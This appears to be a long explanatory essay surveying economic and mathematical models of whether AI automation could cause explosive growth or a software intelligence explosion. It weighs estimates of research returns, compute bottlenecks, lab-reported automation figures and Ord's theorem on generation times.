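Nobody publishes the share of tasks that machines perform, so the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". By its estimates, machines performed 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The model then implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, because machines and people cost the same at that moment but machines improve faster from then on. If the set of automated tasks had stayed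 as it was in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less since then.

The history depends heavily on the chatbot's answers. If the true pace of automation was half the pace in those answers, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

With σ this low, even infinite productivity in large parts of the economy has limited effects. Software is about 2% of American output, and infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise output by about 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of output, output would rise by less than 20%. It would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5, and more than triple if σ were 0.75. These calculations assume that workers stay where they are, so they understate the long-run effect.

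The forward-looking part of the model adds feedback. Automation raises output, output pays for research, and research improves machines, which can then take over more tasks. A single number, Φ, measures the strength of this loop and corresponds to the exponent p in dA/dt = kA^p. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti compare two versions, one in which AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole and one in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

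| | Like all private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Starting rate at which human tasks disappear (x) | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 4.2% in 2020, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long-run outcome | Very slow approach to 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

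In the business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend, and whether machines eventually take over every task makes no visible difference for 75 years. The long-run growth rate, however, equals Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1% a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9% growth, 0.95 would give 19% and 0.98 would give 49%, while anything above 1 means an explosion. No data on past automation could determine Φ that precisely, so the calibration supports a claim about the next few decades but not about later growth.

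In the computer version, weak links delay the explosion but don't prevent it. A simple hyperbola with the same Φ and the same starting growth would become infinite after 23 years, while the full model takes about 40. This version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, which the American economy has not sustained, so the economy is already behind the literal forecast. The model is better read as an estimate of how long weak links would delay an explosion if technical progress were very fast.

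Readers have drawn opposite lessons from this work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes that AI could bring major changes, but that their effect on total growth looks modest for years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of another version of the paper. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide largely to disagreement about whether bottlenecks are serious constraints.

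σ probably matters less to this dispute than it seems. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but even at 0.3, automating 90% of tasks eventually raises output 27-fold. The pace of automation matters more. Growth of 30% a year would require x to be roughly ten times its value for private business and more than four times its value for computers. People who expect AI to learn most office jobs within a decade are predicting roughly that rate. No large sector has come close to it in the past, but that doesn't rule out AI reaching it.

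AI could cause harm quickly even if its economic gains came slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that production improves only when nearly all the links in a chain improve, whereas breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that excels only at programming might add little to output but still help someone attack the financial system.

### Data from work as the driver

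Machines improve through research spending in Jones and Tonetti's model, but through data in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026). Firms that handle legal cases or drive cars record how the work is done, and those records train AI systems to do more of it. Better systems raise production, which generates more data, and unlike most capital, the data do not wear out.

Weak links promote automation in this model because, when tasks complement each other, the economy has to keep producing the ones for which data are scarce, which generates the missing data. If σ is below 1, machines therefore take over every task in the long run. If tasks substitute easily for one another and data from each task help automate only that task, capital can concentrate in tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may stop before it reaches every task. But if data from each task spill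 over to every other, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks, full automation follows whatever the value of σ.

Full automation can take a very long time. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law in time. For example, if it fell in proportion to 1/t, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as reaching 10% did. The rate x would keep shrinking, and growth would slow. If firms can also invest in more capital, output instead becomes infinite in finite time, even with strong complementarity and steeply diminishing returns to data, but the theorem allows this to happen centuries from now.

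Output explodes in both models, but wages eventually stagnate in this one, whereas they exploded in Nordhaus's simulation. Workers generate the data that train their replacements, and in the long run the loss of tasks cancels what they gain from a richer economy.

The assumption that data come from doing the work is plausible for surgery or driving, but less so for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check answers and generate practice problems by itself. If this difference persists, some fields will automate quickly while the rest of the economy still depends on people. Farboodi and colleagues find the same pattern when data flow easily within a core of sectors but only weakly to sectors outside it.

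### Evidence from software and from national output

AI already writes much of the code in use, so software is a good place to look for weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

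Under the weak-links formula with σ at 0.5, a 180% increase in code would raise releases by 30% if writing code made up about 36% of the cost of a release. Unlimited code would raise releases by only 56%. If programmers then moved to the remaining work, such as deciding what to build, testing and review, releases would eventually reach about 2.4 times their original level. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the measured range and nobody has estimated σ for software releases, but it shows that a small early effect is compatible with a much larger one once firms reorganise.

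Slow reorganisation explains the downloads less well. Faster reorganisation would not give users more hours in the day, so additional programs may compete for the same attention. Many of the additional releases may also have little value. In either case, counting code or even finished products overstates their contribution to the economy. The finding supports the weak-link view of AI's effects so far, but it comes from tools that assist programmers. An AI that could also test, design and sell software would remove some of the links that now hold releases back.

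Estimates for whole economies vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over the decade, productivity would rise by about 1% at Acemoglu's upper limit and 7% on Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Both figures are far below explosive growth, but they cover only a decade of partial automation, when weak-link models also predict small effects.

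### Regulation, physical production and human preferences

Laws could keep people in jobs that machines are able to do. Governments might restrict the training of large AI systems, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the use of copyrighted data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules could more easily delay explosive growth than prevent it. A country that abandoned the rules would gain enormous economic and military advantages, and better algorithms and cheaper chips would make restrictions on training harder to enforce every year. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers still got both out, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

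A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription is much easier to enforce than the English ban, which tried to keep a technology from leaving the country, because hospitals are visible and can lose their licences. Such rules can last for decades, and they affect growth as any other weak link does. If they reserved a tenth of all tasks for people and σ were 0.5, output could still rise 100-fold. They would therefore need to be very broad, or delay automation everywhere else, to prevent explosive growth altogether.

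Physical production also limits growth, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build and the supply of land is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the energy in the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that towns and industry could cover roughly a hundred times as much land as they do now. That hundredfold expansion would allow almost 18 years of growth at 30% a year, even if nobody learned to use land more efficiently.

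The time needed for construction seems a stronger objection. Explosive growth requires the stock of factories and equipment to grow by about 30% a year. The nearest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that peak is feasible because AI would help with the building. But China was catching up and could buy or copy machinery that other countries had already designed and tested, while an economy at the technological frontier would have to invent the equipment as well as install it.

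Robots may also lag far behind software. If machines can do office work decades before they can do plumbing and nursing, the gains will be spread over a longer period. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, means growth of only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the gap will be so long and put the slowest plausible transition at 30 to 40 years. Unreliable AI would also delay the gains, because people would have to supervise work that machines could nominally do alone.

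Finally, customers may prefer that a human do the work. Computers have played better chess than any person for years, yet people still pay to watch human champions, and many would prefer a human teacher or therapist to a better machine. Better technology would not remove this weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even if these preferences held back measured output, production of chips, energy or weapons could still explode. They add that the preferences would have to be very strong to matter. If people insisted on human work for a quarter of all tasks and σ were only a third, automating the rest would still raise output eightfold.

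An eightfold rise is explosive growth only if it happens fast. Elsewhere in the same review, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the same two numbers could well be enough to prevent explosive growth if they resulted from unreliable AI, which would also slow the transition. An eightfold rise means growth of 30% a year if spread over eight years, but only about 5% over 40 years, the slowest transition they consider plausible.

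## AI research that speeds up AI research

Explosive growth of the whole economy requires machines to take over nursing, construction and most other work. AI research is a much narrower set of tasks. People do nearly all of it on computers, and it produces better AI. If AI systems could do this one job, progress in AI could accelerate while plumbers and teachers worked as before.

I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) credits Good with coining the phrase, one of the few in this field that later authors widely adopted.

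Good's model is the most specific of the general-form models. It specifies the sector in which the feedback takes hold, but not a winner. Its weak point is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Machines that can do all AI research would probably speed it up at first, but the acceleration would last only if each improvement brought the next one sooner, even as ideas got harder to find.

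### The software loop

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development that could drive an explosion. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training data and other software used in the next systems. This loop needs no new chip factories, so it could run much faster than one that does.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips, H, is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. The research workforce is then L = HA, and the semi-endogenous equation becomes

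dA/dt = δ(HA)^λ A^(1−β) = δH^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since H is constant, this is the familiar case of a workforce that grows in proportion to technology, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is above β. Most authors express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the automated workforce, so the next doubling takes less time.

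If r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates gently. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the pace doubles only after ten doublings, when the software is 1,024 times as efficient. The table keeps λ at 0.6 and varies β.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Doublings until the pace has doubled | Time to the singularity, if the first doubling takes a year |
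|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.09 | never | none |
| 1.07 | 0.97 | 25 | 37 years |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 10 | 15 years |
| 2 | 0.81 | 3.3 | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 3.7 years |

The starting pace matters too. If AI systems supplied ten times as much research labour as the people they replaced, progress would immediately become four times as fast (10^0.6), and every time in the last column would shrink to a quarter. Even with r at 0.83, which is below the threshold, software efficiency would double about sixteen times before progress slowed to its old pace. Those doublings would take a little over eight years, compared with sixteen at the old pace.

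The equation also assumes that every gain feeds back at once, whereas Ord objects that each new generation of AI takes time to build.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r rely on data on human research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, and their estimates of r range from 1 to 4. Based on these figures, they think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

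Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects other published estimates, most of which are lower.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies wholly above 1. But all these figures depend on how researchers measure effort. AI companies have hired more people while also buying far more computing power for experiments. If researchers count only people, they attribute to staff some progress that came from the extra chips, so their estimate of r is too high for a loop in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

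### Help from other sectors

The software loop does not have to reach the threshold by itself. Davidson and colleagues model a network in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. Suppose that the rate of progress in software is proportional to software^0.8 × chips^0.3, where each word stands for that technology's level, and that the rate of progress in chips is proportional to chips^0.8 × software^0.3. If either sector advanced alone, its exponent would be 0.8 and its percentage growth rate would fall, but if they advance together, the exponents add up to 1.1 and growth is hyperbolic. In a larger network the exponents form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue takes the place of p.

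Higher output also pays for more research and chips. This can happen within a single company long before it is visible in national statistics, because revenue from one model helps buy the hardware for the next.

A simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. The result requires two assumptions: that AI has fully automated software research and that it has automated 5% of other sectors. The six years exclude the time needed to automate software research, which is the most disputed step. The figure for growth in software researchers, 110% a year, is also uncertain because, as Tadepalli notes, Davidson and colleagues inferred it from their calibration instead of measuring it.

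The date is therefore weak evidence about when the acceleration would happen. The more useful result is that a small amount of automation elsewhere can make up for a software loop that is slightly too weak on its own. The acceleration would then be less sudden than one that needs only new software, because it would have to wait for factories and investment.

### Two conditions instead of one

Writing the workforce as L = HA treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI would replace a brilliant one.

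Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Efficiency includes doing the same tasks better. Both kinds of progress are necessary because the tasks complement each other.

His baseline for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise research output at most 5.9-fold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 99% of the tasks, but the available chips supplied only as much labour as the existing staff, research output could at most double. With the same chips, making AI more capable spreads the same number of automated researchers over more tasks. Their number grows only if AI becomes more efficient.

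An explosion requires two numbers to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

In this model, a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. The smaller of η and μ determines whether progress accelerates.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Each year, the same computing power does about 2.5 times as much AI work, while staff numbers at the leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

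Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then assumes that the amount of work in very long tasks declines with task length according to a power law, which he fits to METR's tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people.

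| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

(The interval for capability returns surrounds a median of 2.01, well below the baseline, because the simulations often draw less favourable inputs.)

An explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 simulations. This figure is the share of draws from input ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, because different ranges would give a different share. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

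Even the baseline depends on which evidence one trusts. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth and gives half the weight to falling prices for running open models, which he considers closest to what he needs to measure. With equal weights, efficiency returns would be 0.92 and the loop would fizzle out. One of the four estimates is about a tenth of the others because it excludes improvements that help mainly in larger training runs. Using that estimate alone, efficiency returns would be 0.1.

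The capability estimate has a larger margin but relies on much more extrapolation. Only 15 of the tasks behind it take people more than four hours, and none has a measured time above 18.5 hours, while a research project can last months. METR's tasks are also automatically scored and clearly scoped, unlike much research. Capability returns fall to about 1.4 at the bottom of his range for the power law, with his other inputs at their baselines. This is still enough for an explosion, provided that long projects resemble a series of longer METR tasks.

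Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, so it does not describe fully automated research. It also treats superhuman judgement about what to research as only a gain in efficiency, whereas such judgement plays a large role in the scenario *AI 2027*.

### How strong the loop is now

AI already helps with AI research, so economists can study how this feeds back into AI progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff or hardware. They prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration" to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback and others only for research without humans.

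In their calibration, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates only if that product exceeds 1. The numbers measure how much software improves with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

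They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better software has the same effect as more chips. Each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

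The actual effect seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain.

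Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, they think it would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs chips. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs, making it four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)).

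But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 17% a point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, instead of threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% average. In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Based on their evidence, the loop was more likely than not too weak over this period, but that evidence provides little information about the next few years.

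### What the laboratories report

The companies publish several figures on AI's part in their research, and all of them point upwards.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Productivity gain according to Anthropic staff | About fourfold |
| Productivity gain according to technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4-fold to twofold |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
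| How often Claude made a better research decision than a person | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |

These figures measure different things, and few measure research progress. More code does not necessarily mean better models. The rise in computing for AI coding shows what OpenAI is willing to spend and suggests that its staff find the help valuable, but computing is an input to research rather than a measure of progress. Users' estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and a METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI slowed down experienced programmers.

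Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, but its staff could still have become four times as productive. If that gain raises research effort 1.6-fold, and λ (the exponent on research effort) is 0.6, progress becomes only about a third faster.

Anthropic's figure of 26% comes closest to the input used in the singularity models. The company sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own AI models rate how far AI had automated each one. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks could raise research output by a factor of at most 2.2. The same formula gives a maximum of about 370 if the share reaches 90%, so here too a modest early effect does little to rule out a large later one.

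The speed of the change allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work led by AI rose from 1% to 26% in six months, so the share led by people shrank at a rate of about 0.6 a year. His baseline implies a rate of 2.5. With 0.6 and his other inputs unchanged, capability returns would be 0.8 instead of 3.45, and the loop would fail on capability as well. This check may understate AI's capability, because a company may let people lead work that AI could already do. But it covers real research projects, unlike METR's tasks.

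### Whether ideas run out

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the growth an intelligence explosion requires is implausible. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. A claim this unusual starts with a low probability and needs very good evidence. Many quantities, including world population, have grown rapidly for a time and then levelled off.

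He is right that a few years of fast growth cannot establish a sustained explosion. But growth by several orders of magnitude is not unusual for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. The forecast is unusual in that such growth would continue, and even speed up, without more people or chips.

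Thorstad also asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow a thousandfold. The software models measure efficiency instead, which leaves open how much more capable that efficiency makes an AI. On the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, software that is 1,024 times as efficient adds about 45 points to the capabilities index, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. In the example with r = 1.2, AI would therefore become far more capable by the time its progress had only doubled in speed. Nobody knows whether another 45 points would put a machine as far above people as people are above mice.

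Thorstad's other main argument is that good ideas become harder to find, and he sees no reason to expect AI to be an exception. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

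The model of the software loop already accounts for this difficulty through β. Medicine also lacks the feedback, since better AI software in effect produces more AI researchers, but a better drug does not produce more drug researchers. Declining productivity in other fields therefore shows that β is positive, but not that r is below 1.

The size of β is a more serious problem. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy imply an r of only 0.32, while the rough calculation for computer chips implies about 5. The loop will die out quickly if AI research resembles the average industry, but progress will accelerate sharply if it resembles chip design. Most direct estimates for AI fall between these values, close to 1, so general evidence about declining research productivity cannot settle which outcome to expect.

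### Copies, narrow skills and spurts

Estimates from human research may not apply to AI workers. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research but progress to look closer to linear than exponential. Thousands of copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, so additional copies soon add little. People also struggle to direct so many copies, since a researcher can use three or four agents well but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.

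In the equation, this objection means a lower λ. If duplication among AI copies made λ half as large as it is for people, r would also halve, and Tadepalli's 1.07 would become 0.53. But copies of an AI could share everything they learn, while human researchers at rival companies keep results secret and repeat each other's work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Supervising hundreds of agents should become less of a problem as AI learns to set its own tasks, though the limit on useful ideas may remain.

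Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues similarly conclude that AI research agents could become excellent at optimising algorithms while gaining little in skills that are harder to check. Software progress might then speed up without a comparable effect on the economy, where weak links would slow the gains anyway.

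The result could be a brief spurt of progress. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one of them, reducing that process's computing to zero would just double overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A few months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence for an explosion unless the bottleneck was also improving. A spurt might still lead to further acceleration, because a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

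### Experiments on scarce hardware

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went into experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A laboratory that added a million automated researchers but no hardware might produce far more ideas than it could test.

Counting the computing power used for experiments weakens the case for an explosion. Tadepalli's model leaves it out, but he also gives a measure of research effort in which experiments account for about two thirds of the inputs. On that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. If better software multiplied only the researchers, only the remaining third of the inputs would grow, and the returns would be about 0.27.

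The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. An algorithm that halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality lets the same chips test twice as many ideas at that level. If this held for every experiment, the figure would return to 0.80. It would rise further if skilled AI researchers could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, and on these numbers the loop would not cross the threshold without that.

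Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research computing and human researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so additional researchers could make up for scarce chips. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, and adding researchers without it doesn't help.

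The two results support opposite forecasts, and ten years of data from four companies are not enough to show which is right. The pessimistic version may be flawed, though. Over those ten years, experiments at the largest scale needed more compute because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest scale would stop growing, so the compute needed for these experiments would not necessarily keep rising.

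Scarce hardware could also limit the value of the discoveries. Researchers retrained older AI designs and were able to explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed only about 2.6. If future discoveries are similar, an automated laboratory might invent excellent algorithms but have too few chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an explanation that is more favourable to the loop. Companies were rapidly adding chips, so they had strong reason to look for algorithms that work best at a large scale and little reason to look for ones that suit fixed hardware, and no one knows how many of those exist.

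An AI company could directly test how much its research depends on computing power by giving some research teams more chips and others more researchers or AI agents, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

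## Feedback that runs in rounds, and whether a singularity could be seen coming

The equation for the software loop leaves out the time an AI company needs to train, test and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord argues that whether growth can end in a singularity depends largely on the length of this delay, and much less on the size of the gains.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

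Ord's counterexample to the power law, dA/dt = A log(A), outruns every exponential but has no singularity. To show why, he replaces kA^p in the usual equation with a general function f(A) and asks how long A takes to become infinite. At any level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

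If the integral is infinite, there is no singularity. For f(A) = A log(A), the time needed to reach a level A grows as log(log(A)). This rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite at any finite time.

Such growth can still be enormous. Suppose that A follows dA/dt = 0.03·A log(A), with A₀ = e, so that it starts out growing at 3% a year. It rises a millionfold in 90 years and by a factor of 10^80 in 174 years. At a steady 3% a year, the same increases would take 460 and 6,140 years.

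Ord thinks this form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Kurzweil justified his double exponential similarly. But the class is narrow, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, and if ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth can become slower than exponential. If improvement were continuous, Ord would regard the class as little more than an interesting footnote.

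### When improvement comes in rounds

Let A_n be the level of AI after n rounds of improvement, and let each round add f(A_n). With f(A) = A² and A starting at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time, A instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes 10^13 in the sixth round. A grows doubly exponentially but is finite at any given time, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

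A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some fixed date, which is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, T_n, and writes ΔA_n for the gain in that round. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

Σ T_n converges and Σ ΔA_n diverges to +∞.

A singularity requires the rounds to take a finite total time and their gains to add up to infinity. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. The gains don't have to grow, since each round can add the same amount as the last, or even somewhat less.

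Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems take over the research that keeps this going. Faster computers make these researchers work faster, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The singularity comes after four years. By then the model has become absurd as a description of chip-making, because after ten doublings the engineers (or their AI successors) would have to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips in 17 hours.

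The original equations, which Sandberg sets out, also include money. The research community, C, consists of people and AI systems and grows at a rate of Rx, where R is spending on AI and x is computing power per dollar. The growth rate of x is proportional to C. If x doubles every four years at first, and spending initially adds as much research capacity each year as the whole human community supplies, the singularity comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it comes after 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

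Hans Moravec found that rounds can shrink much more slowly than in this example and still produce a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds fit into 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit. A thousand rounds take 15 years, and a million take 29. The boundary between these outcomes is a speed-up of roughly n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on, just above the second case.

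Whether growth leads to a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it is along the way. Ord gives two extreme examples, and the one without a singularity is far more alarming for anyone trying to prepare. In both, we can take the first round to last a year. In the first example, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A exceeds 10^600 after 25 months, but there is never a singularity. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after about a century, but A rises by only about 20 in the first 18 years, even though rounds by then take a tenth of a second.

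### A floor under the generation time

If no round can be shorter than some fixed length, the first sum in the theorem diverges and a singularity is impossible. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else changed.

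If no round in the simplified Solomonoff model can take less than a month, the limit takes effect after five doublings, shortly before the end of year four. At the end of that year, when computer speed would become infinite without the limit, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth depends on how much each round adds. A fixed amount gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising, growth remains super-exponential, but still without a singularity. Ord finds the fixed percentage plausible and describes the phases that would follow. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As machines take over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once research is fully automated and rounds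 cannot shrink further, progress settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, it levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might set that ceiling, in which case it could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

Only the second phase is super-exponential. A hyperbola fitted to it would give a date for a singularity, but that date would pass uneventfully during the third phase, when growth would be fast but exponential. Ord describes the shape of this growth but does not forecast it, since he does not estimate how long each phase would last or how fast the third would be.

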